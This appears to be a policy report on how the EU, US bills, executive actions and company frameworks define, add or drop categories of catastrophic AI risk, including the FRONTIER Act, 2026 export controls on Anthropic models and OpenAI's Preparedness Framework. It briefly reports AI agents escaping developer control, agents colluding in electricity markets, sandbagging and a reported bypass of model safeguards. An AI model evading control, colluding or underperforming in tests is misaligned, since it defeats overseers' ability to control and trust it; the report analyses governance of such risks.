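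The Office's access to models was also untested before August. By May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without obtaining access, and it welcomed OpenAI's offer to let it examine GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British AI Security Institute, which does not enforce any law, had already tested Mythos. The Commission has since gained the power to require access, but no enforcement reported by early December involved the Commission examining a model itself.

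Staffing may matter more than legal powers. When the Code came out in July 2025, its chairs wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that staff constantly had urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. They proposed a foresight unit to do this. The scientific panel can do some of the same work, but its members are outside advisers, and they can issue an alert only if a majority agrees.

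## Who can change the list of risks in American laws and bills?

In most cases, only the legislature can change the list of risks. American laws and bills on frontier AI usually define the risks they cover in a closed list, then let an agency change other things, such as the tests, the reporting forms or the size of the companies covered. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, shows how far this flexibility can go. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, wrote it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and introduced it on 23 July 2026. This account is current as of early December 2026.

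### What the FRONTIER Act counts as a catastrophic risk

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a risk as catastrophic if it is material and foreseeable, and if the model would play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or in causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

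- it gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The list therefore includes both CBRN misuse and loss of control. The loss-of-control item is broader than it looks, and would probably cover an agent that killed people by a method nobody had foreseen, because murder can be committed in any number of ways. But murder and theft also depend on intent, and lawyers would have to argue about what intent means for software. The list is much narrower on human misuse, where it covers only the named weapons. It would not cover a model that helped someone bring down a crowded bridge with ordinary tools.

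The minimum of 50 people or $1 billion applies to foreseeable harm, so the government would not have to wait for a disaster. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading companies have disclosed caused deaths or damage on that scale. The July attack on Hugging Face might still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, but only if someone showed that a similar escape could foreseeably do that much harm. The total harm from many small incidents does not count, however large, and neither does a fall in share prices.

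A developer following the EU's Code ought to consider the agents that collude in electricity markets, but they would be hard to fit into this definition. Withholding supply is not a cyberattack, and it is not obviously theft or extortion. An American developer could leave such collusion out of its risk assessment and still comply fully with the FRONTIER Act.

The bill also excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". That makes it harder for a developer to argue, as the Beam report did for chemical weapons, that its model is safe because other companies' models are just as dangerous. A developer could still try, since the first item on the list covers only help that is "not publicly available", and anyone can download some of those other models.

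No clause in the bill lets an agency add a fourth item to the list or lower the floor. The powers to make rules about safety frameworks and outside assessments depend on "catastrophic risk" as the bill defines it. The duty to report incidents is a little wider, because it covers any "loss of control" of a frontier model, with no minimum number of casualties. The Commerce Department would therefore probably hear about an attack like July's within 72 hours of the developer recognising it. The department could also require more details in these reports by regulation. But a developer that discovered an unlisted danger before anything went wrong would not have to report it.

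### What the Commerce Department could change

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to make the rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office calls this power a "narrow notice-and-comment rulemaking authority". In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the usual American procedure, an agency proposes a rule, takes public comments and then issues the rule.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the written policies in which developers explain which severe risks they assess and what they do about them. The Under Secretary would then have to review these requirements at least once a year. If a biological test became too easy for new models, the Under Secretary could probably require a harder one without asking Congress. But the bill defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so the Under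 Secretary could not require frameworks to cover mass persuasion.

The power over coverage works in only one direction. The bill applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties depend on revenue and spending:

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Report on each new model; report safety incidents |
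| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework; register; have a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed body for continuing assessment |

Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary may "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, and must consider every two years whether to do so. Nothing in the section allows a reduction. The Under Secretary must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the thresholds, even though such advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. According to Trahan's office, the aim is to "reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", but the Under Secretary could pursue that aim only by releasing companies from the rules. Congress would have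 to amend the law to cover a dangerous model below the threshold, or a specialised biology model that fell outside the definition of a general-purpose model.

The revenue tests leave another gap. A laboratory that spends billions on research but sells almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would not have to publish a framework or have an auditor. The gap matters most for loss of control, which can happen without a product or customers.

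### Independent verification organisations

The bill is most flexible about tests. Every very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body that assesses whether a developer manages its risks adequately. An IVO would judge whether the developer's framework is good enough, whereas the yearly audit of large developers checks only whether a company has followed its own framework.

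A body that wants a licence must submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods and how it will ensure they "keep pace" with changes in frontier models. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and must revoke it if new technology makes the methods obsolete. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise on both decisions.

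Suppose an IVO tests whether a model can help someone repair a failed attempt to grow a virus, and soon every new model passes. The IVO can bring in a harder test under its own plan, without waiting for a regulation. If it keeps using the old one, a panel of biologists can advise the Under Secretary to take away its licence. The IVO can also lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it warned about the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The licence is the main check on IVOs, since the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits.

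IVOs would also see new evidence fairly quickly. They would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would assess the risks of a model's internal use as well as its release. They would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an emergent capability had undermined an earlier favourable finding. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time in response to a significant change in risk, for example after an incident.

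But an IVO uses the same list of risks as everyone else. Under the bill, it judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and only the three kinds of incident count as catastrophic. An IVO that noticed a model becoming very good at manipulating voters could mention this to the developer, but it would have no grounds for finding the developer's safeguards inadequate. It also wouldn't risk losing its licence if it didn't check for this ability.

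More than eighteen months could also pass between enactment and the first required assessment. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules and must then license a first IVO, after which existing developers have up to a year to hire one. The bill would also require Congress's auditors to report every year on the market for IVOs, which suggests its drafters are unsure whether enough suitable organisations will exist.

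### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an *imminent* catastrophic risk. This power would apply to any frontier developer, including small ones that do not need an IVO. An IVO that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

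The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and lasts for up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary normally warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has thirty days to hold it and decide. If both take all the time allowed, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses.

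A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as long as the danger continues, but must make a new finding each time. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. It generally cannot challenge a provisional order there until a final order follows, unless it claims the law itself is unconstitutional.

If the Secretary has published methods for assessing a danger, a final order must include an assessment that uses them, but a provisional order does not need one. A provisional order could therefore help with a new way of making a weapon or escaping control before there is an agreed test for it, but not with a new kind of harm, because an imminent catastrophic risk must still be one of the three on the list.

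The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use that ground for improvised measures such as the nearly three-week suspension that, according to CNA, the government forced on Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. They could still respond to dangers outside the list with whatever powers they had under other laws, but they would have to improvise, because the government's most carefully designed procedure would cover only the dangers Congress had listed.

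### What would be left to the states

States can often act before Congress, but the bill would limit what they could add. It would bar them from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations of those risks, and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so it evidently does not take "new" to exempt existing duties. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and enforce general laws.

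The bill would almost certainly block California from requiring an extra biological test by outside evaluators on every frontier model, because the test concerns a risk on the federal list. California would have a better argument for requiring developers to publish tests for mass manipulation. The clauses on disclosure and audits refer to "catastrophic risks", which the bill limits to its three kinds of incident, so the state could argue that those clauses don't cover manipulation. It would have more trouble requiring companies to *report* manipulation, because the clause on incident reporting covers safety and security incidents in general. Developers would probably contest all of this, and a state could not be sure of its powers until the courts had decided.

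The protection from state law also covers every company that builds an AI model, including the many that would have no duties under the bill. A state that wanted to audit the makers of small biology models might have to defend its law in court, even though no federal auditor would be examining those companies.

Supporters say the federal approach can deal with change. When Obernolte and Trahan published an earlier draft in June, Obernolte said that it "protects Americans from emerging risks", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The yearly reviews, replaceable tests and emergency orders in the July bill give this claim some support. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, replied that the draft would stop state lawmakers from "addressing emerging AI harms". He argued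 that the states had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled.

Carson was criticising the June draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), that draft would have frozen state laws on how developers build models, but for only three years unless Congress renewed the freeze. The July bill blocks fewer kinds of state law and has no expiry date. On balance, this makes his objection stronger for biological weapons and loss of control, where states would permanently lose the power to add duties, and weaker for risks that Congress left out. The June draft's transparency and auditing duties would also have expired after three years, so Congress would have had to vote again on the whole scheme, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The July bill would not require Congress to revisit the list.

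### Who may change what

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, with the same floor. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who is covered. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, and the legislature would have to enact any change the Department recommends. The Department can recommend covering more developers, whereas the federal Under Secretary could only reduce the number covered.

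SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, had a more open list of risks. In its original form, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection from lawsuits. Each body would have had to explain how it would deal with high-impact risks, "including" cyberattack, CBRN threats, malign persuasion and models acting autonomously. Because the list gave only examples, a certifying body could have added a risk to its plan without a change in the law. But certification was voluntary, so a developer that disliked the new risk could have chosen another certifier or none. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, but it had no list of risks.

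Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 that the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems before release. The Department could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. That is almost as hard as passing a new law, because both chambers must approve the resolution and the president normally signs it. A bill that Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced in December 2024 was aimed at biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It would have required officials to send Congress recommendations every two years, but left the decision to Congress.

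Anthropic's draft bill has the shortest list, covering only biological weapons, cyberattack and escape from the developer's control. Baker Botts traces it to a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. That framework would cover developers of very large models whose yearly revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A laboratory with no revenue could qualify through its research spending, which closes one gap in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, whereas IVOs would need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA. It is weaker against new dangers because the government would have a shorter list and would have to persuade a judge before a model could be stopped.

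Two Senate proposals from 2026 would give more work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Whether NIST could test for a new kind of danger would depend on how the final law defined the purpose of that process. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have NIST write standards for systems "capable of causing catastrophic harm". The risks it lists include cyberattack, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control and agents that escape from test environments. If Congress enacted the general phrase and kept these risks as examples, NIST might be able to add a risk itself, which no other federal proposal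 in the table clearly allows.

| Law or bill | Who could add a kind of risk | What else could change, and through whom |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | State legislature | The Department of Technology recommends changes to who is covered |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | State legislature | The new AI office can ask developers for more information and recommend amendments |
| California, SB 813 (2025 text) | Private certifiers, in plans approved by the attorney general | The certifiers choose their tests |
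| California, AB 1405 (2025 text) | Nobody: it has no list | A state agency enrols auditors |
| Romney and colleagues' bill (2024) | Congress | Officials send recommendations every two years |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Congress | The Energy Department proposes which systems to cover; Congress must approve |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Congress | The Commerce Department revises framework rules and raises thresholds; IVOs update tests |
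| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Congress | The Commerce Department can ask a judge to halt a model, over listed risks only |
| Warner's SAFE AI Act (2026) | Depends on the wording of NIST's mandate | NIST leads the testing |
| Cantwell's framework (2026) | Possibly NIST | NIST writes the standards |

### Congress after the midterms

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September that the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and that the House could vote in December on a package including it. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

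Trahan may introduce a revised version of the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, so states could add their own duties if these were stricter than the federal ones. She also wanted new disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The bill was only about four months old, and Trahan, one of its authors, already thought it needed to cover another risk. The July text would not have allowed any agency to add that risk.

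Other members of Congress are writing separate bills for particular dangers. Crowell & Moring lists proposals to ban superintelligence, to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place, and to require developers to be able to shut their systems down. If Congress passed several of these, each statute would add a risk with a different definition and possibly a different agency.

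In the Senate, the most important talks involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the negotiations. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026), the negotiators were considering a "duty of care". Under this proposal, the Commerce Secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and sent government auditors to test its products.

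A general duty of this kind might cover a new risk as soon as a reasonable developer ought to know about it. But Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable", and the senators were also discussing a role for the courts and limits on state laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. On 21 November, WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Cruz hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

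AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on 4 December about which core ideas could make it into a final law. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether to override state laws or create a Senate committee for AI.

President Trump could also veto whatever they pass, and Reuters reported in September that he had suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Lau and colleagues estimate that Democrats will hold 56 of 100 seats in the new Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 more votes in the Senate and about 31 in the House. If Congress overrode a veto to pass a law with a closed list of risks, it would have to override another to add a risk that the president opposed.

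## What happened when the US government restricted models without a licensing law?

In June 2026, the US government forced two of the most advanced AI models off the market for 18 days, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. It used export controls, which normally govern sales to foreigners. Officials acted on a new risk within days because an existing law gave them broad power, but they never published the standard the models had failed. This account covers events up to early December 2026.

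### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

In April, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this caused great concern in Washington. By May the White House had drafted an executive order giving officials 90 days to examine a model before its release, but President Trump abandoned it, as Tom's Hardware reported. Some people in the discussions wanted mandatory tests. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, with keeping the tests voluntary and cutting the period to 30 days.

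Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version of Mythos 5 open to the public, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even its own foreign employees in the United States. It could not separate foreigners from its other users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

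On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes OpenAI as saying that the government had requested the limited release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

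The government was soon choosing who got early access to other new models as well, according to two people who spoke to CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

### What the June order covers

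The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials.

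A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

The order covers models based on what they can do, so it avoids the problems of a compute threshold. Officials can also make the benchmark harder without consulting anyone outside the government. But developers cannot look up the threshold and may have to ask the NSA whether a model is covered.

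The order is much less flexible about risks. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not meet the order's definition, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The president could fix this with another order, without a vote in Congress, but the scheme is as easy to revoke as Biden's reporting duty was.

The framework that officials built under the order may already be broader. In July, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) described it as also addressing "other national-security concerns". The administration had completed it by early August, according to PYMNTS's *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (2026), and went through it with leading companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026),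 in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the framework's contents. It reportedly applies to closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told her that nobody had clearly defined either phrase. If that is right, officials could extend the framework to cover biological weapons, or agents that escape their developers, by deciding that these are national security risks. No other regime in this report could add a risk so easily. But developers who wanted to test a model before submitting it would have to guess which risks to test for.

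A mix of administration officials, rather than one agency, will reportedly run the reviews. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, has separate voluntary agreements with developers. These cover biosecurity and chemical weapons as well as cyber, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm. So the government can already test for CBRN misuse if the developer agrees.

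The framework looks weaker on loss of control. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, but by then a company may have been using a model internally for months. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited access for the company's own staff, which might at least prevent an escape that month. Nolan's sources also thought that the framework left out open-weight models. That omission is odd because anyone can download these models, and the developer cannot take them back afterward.

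### How a letter could take effect in days

The export controls came from a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited two powers. The first, from the Act, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, from the department's regulations, lets it inform a company that a particular export needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

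Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is-informed" letter. The department sends it privately to one company, without first proposing a rule or inviting comments, and the company must then apply for a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

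The department was applying a familiar procedure to something new. Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to the model's weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The rule on military intelligence also concerns specific countries, while the letter covered every foreigner.

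An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) sent Lutnick questions about the new use of export law. Lutnick withdrew the controls twelve days later, so neither the courts nor Congress had much time to examine them.

The same power might work quite well against CBRN misuse. Just Security points out that the department can also send these letters about activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, and a model that helps foreigners make a biological weapon seems to fit that category better than a hacking model fits military intelligence. But export controls do not themselves stop Americans from using a model. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users, and a developer that checked nationality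 could have kept serving them.

Export law is poorly suited to dealing with loss of control. If an agent escapes from an American company's test and damages computers in the United States, there may be no export for the department to control. The department could require the company to apply for a licence for its foreign engineers, but that would disrupt the company's work without making the agent safer.

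### Was this licensing?

The government's justification was that foreign spies might exploit the models. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter named military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. It could reportedly make a model find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. If officials believed this, they had good reason not to spend months on a public rulemaking. Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis.

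Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. If so, it is unclear why the government restricted only Anthropic's. The public cannot judge who was right, because the government published no evidence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

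It is also unclear what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote in the letter of 26 June that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The letter gave no further detail. The public documents about the case do not show which safeguards would be enough for another developer with a similar model.

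The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to de facto licensing. In its view, the administration now sets the standards for powerful models, chooses who may use them early and decides when the public gets them, all without authority from Congress. It also sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat behind each later request. The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

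Some of the critics come from outside the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made much the same charge on 26 June. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

The charge is true for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, since Anthropic needed a licence from 12 June until Lutnick lifted the requirement. It is less clear for GPT-5.6. Nobody has reported a legal order to OpenAI, and the company could in principle have refused. But the government had just shut down a competitor's product, and few companies would have wanted to risk the consequences of refusing.

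The export controls, which the Center also calls a stark contradiction of the June order, contradicted it politically but not legally. The disclaimer covers only what "this section" authorises, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. A separate article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme with no statute behind it. Lutnick was relying on a statute, although he may have interpreted it too broadly.

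Secrecy is the biggest weakness in the government's case. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it designated the company a "supply chain risk". Because the government published no criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were responding to the model or to the company. The Center also suggests that a president might favour an ally's model, or secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. It has no evidence that this happened, but nobody outside the process could rule it out.

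NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more hopeful about the June order, because any workable mandatory regime would need a government benchmark for dangerous capability. The work on the benchmark would indeed still be useful if Congress later passed a licensing law. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. Anthropic's October draft bill would leave that decision to a judge, while the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would keep more of the speed with which the government acted in June.

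### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump calls it morally binding.

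The accord names more risks than the June order. The companies are to monitor their models in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, and to ensure that the models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. These terms cover much of CBRN misuse and the kind of escape seen in July. The word "like" also leaves room for other risks, so the signatories could start monitoring a new danger the day it appeared, without anyone's permission.

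Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so one company's auditor might examine a new danger while another's ignores it. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could reduce such differences. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

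| Measure in 2026 | Risks it names | Who has a legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Cyber capabilities | Federal officials only |
| Export control letter, 12 June | Use by foreign military intelligence | Anthropic, until 30 June |
| Request to OpenAI, June | None made public | Nobody |
| Voluntary framework, August | "National security risks", reportedly undefined | No developer, as far as is known |
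| White House accord, 29 September | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking | Nobody |

The accord could still have some legal effect in time. The law firm Arnold & Porter writes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at the 3 December meeting, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the deadline is a voluntary commitment, so missing it would not break the law.

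In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the group commissioned a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control" at its first meeting, so CBRN misuse and loss of control are both at least partly on its agenda. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

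The group can only make recommendations, and its report is due around the start of February 2027. Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic majorities in Congress have promised extensive oversight of AI companies. Democratic-led committees could subpoena the August framework.

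## How have companies and government testers added and dropped risk categories?

A company can change its list of risks by publishing a new document. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, about ten weeks after announcing an upcoming revision, whereas the EU took about eight months to pass the law that added two bans to the AI Act. But companies can drop risks as quickly as they add them, without outside approval. This account is current as of late November 2026 for OpenAI, and gives the date of each change by the other companies and the government institutes.

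### OpenAI's first two lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risks: cyberattack, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. It rated each from low to critical, and OpenAI would release a model only if every risk was rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. The company admitted the list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning risk categories nobody had identified yet.

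In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it would publish a revised version of its framework later that year, with refined thresholds and safeguards. The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out on 15 April and also changed the risk categories. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these before each release the framework covers, and must have safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold.

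The new version also has five "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet consider ready for tracking. They are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging (performing differently in a test than in real use), undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to the harm.
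2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the event has happened.

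Outsiders can use these criteria to check OpenAI's decisions and to see which kinds of danger will be hard to add to the list.

### Does persuasion fail the test?

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria" but did not say which criteria they failed. The most likely one is severity. If a foreign government used a model to swing an election, the harm to democracy would be serious, but it would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe unless mass casualties or enormous economic losses followed. Persuasion also tends to work slowly, although an election result can be very hard to reverse.

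Persuasion fits the other criteria better. Propaganda existed long before 2021, but the fourth criterion takes account of scale and cost, and the 2023 framework warned that models could make persuasive content at almost no cost. Researchers can measure persuasion at the lower levels. The 2023 framework's "medium" level was a model about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, and researchers can test that on volunteers. Its "high" level was a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which is much harder to test.

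The case for dropping persuasion is therefore reasonable, but OpenAI seems to have applied the criteria more generously to self-improvement. Speeding up AI research does not itself kill anyone, but OpenAI tracks this capability because rapid progress could produce new dangers faster than the company can detect and control them. One could make a similar argument about persuasion, since mass manipulation could lead to a war. The criteria leave a lot to OpenAI's judgement. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

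OpenAI also gave practical reasons, saying that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions and that it already banned political campaigning and lobbying with its products and investigated influence operations. This makes some sense, since a propagandist can spread a campaign over thousands of harmless-looking requests, and testing a model before release would reveal little about such a campaign. However, OpenAI's framework no longer sets a level of persuasive ability at which the company must hold a model back.

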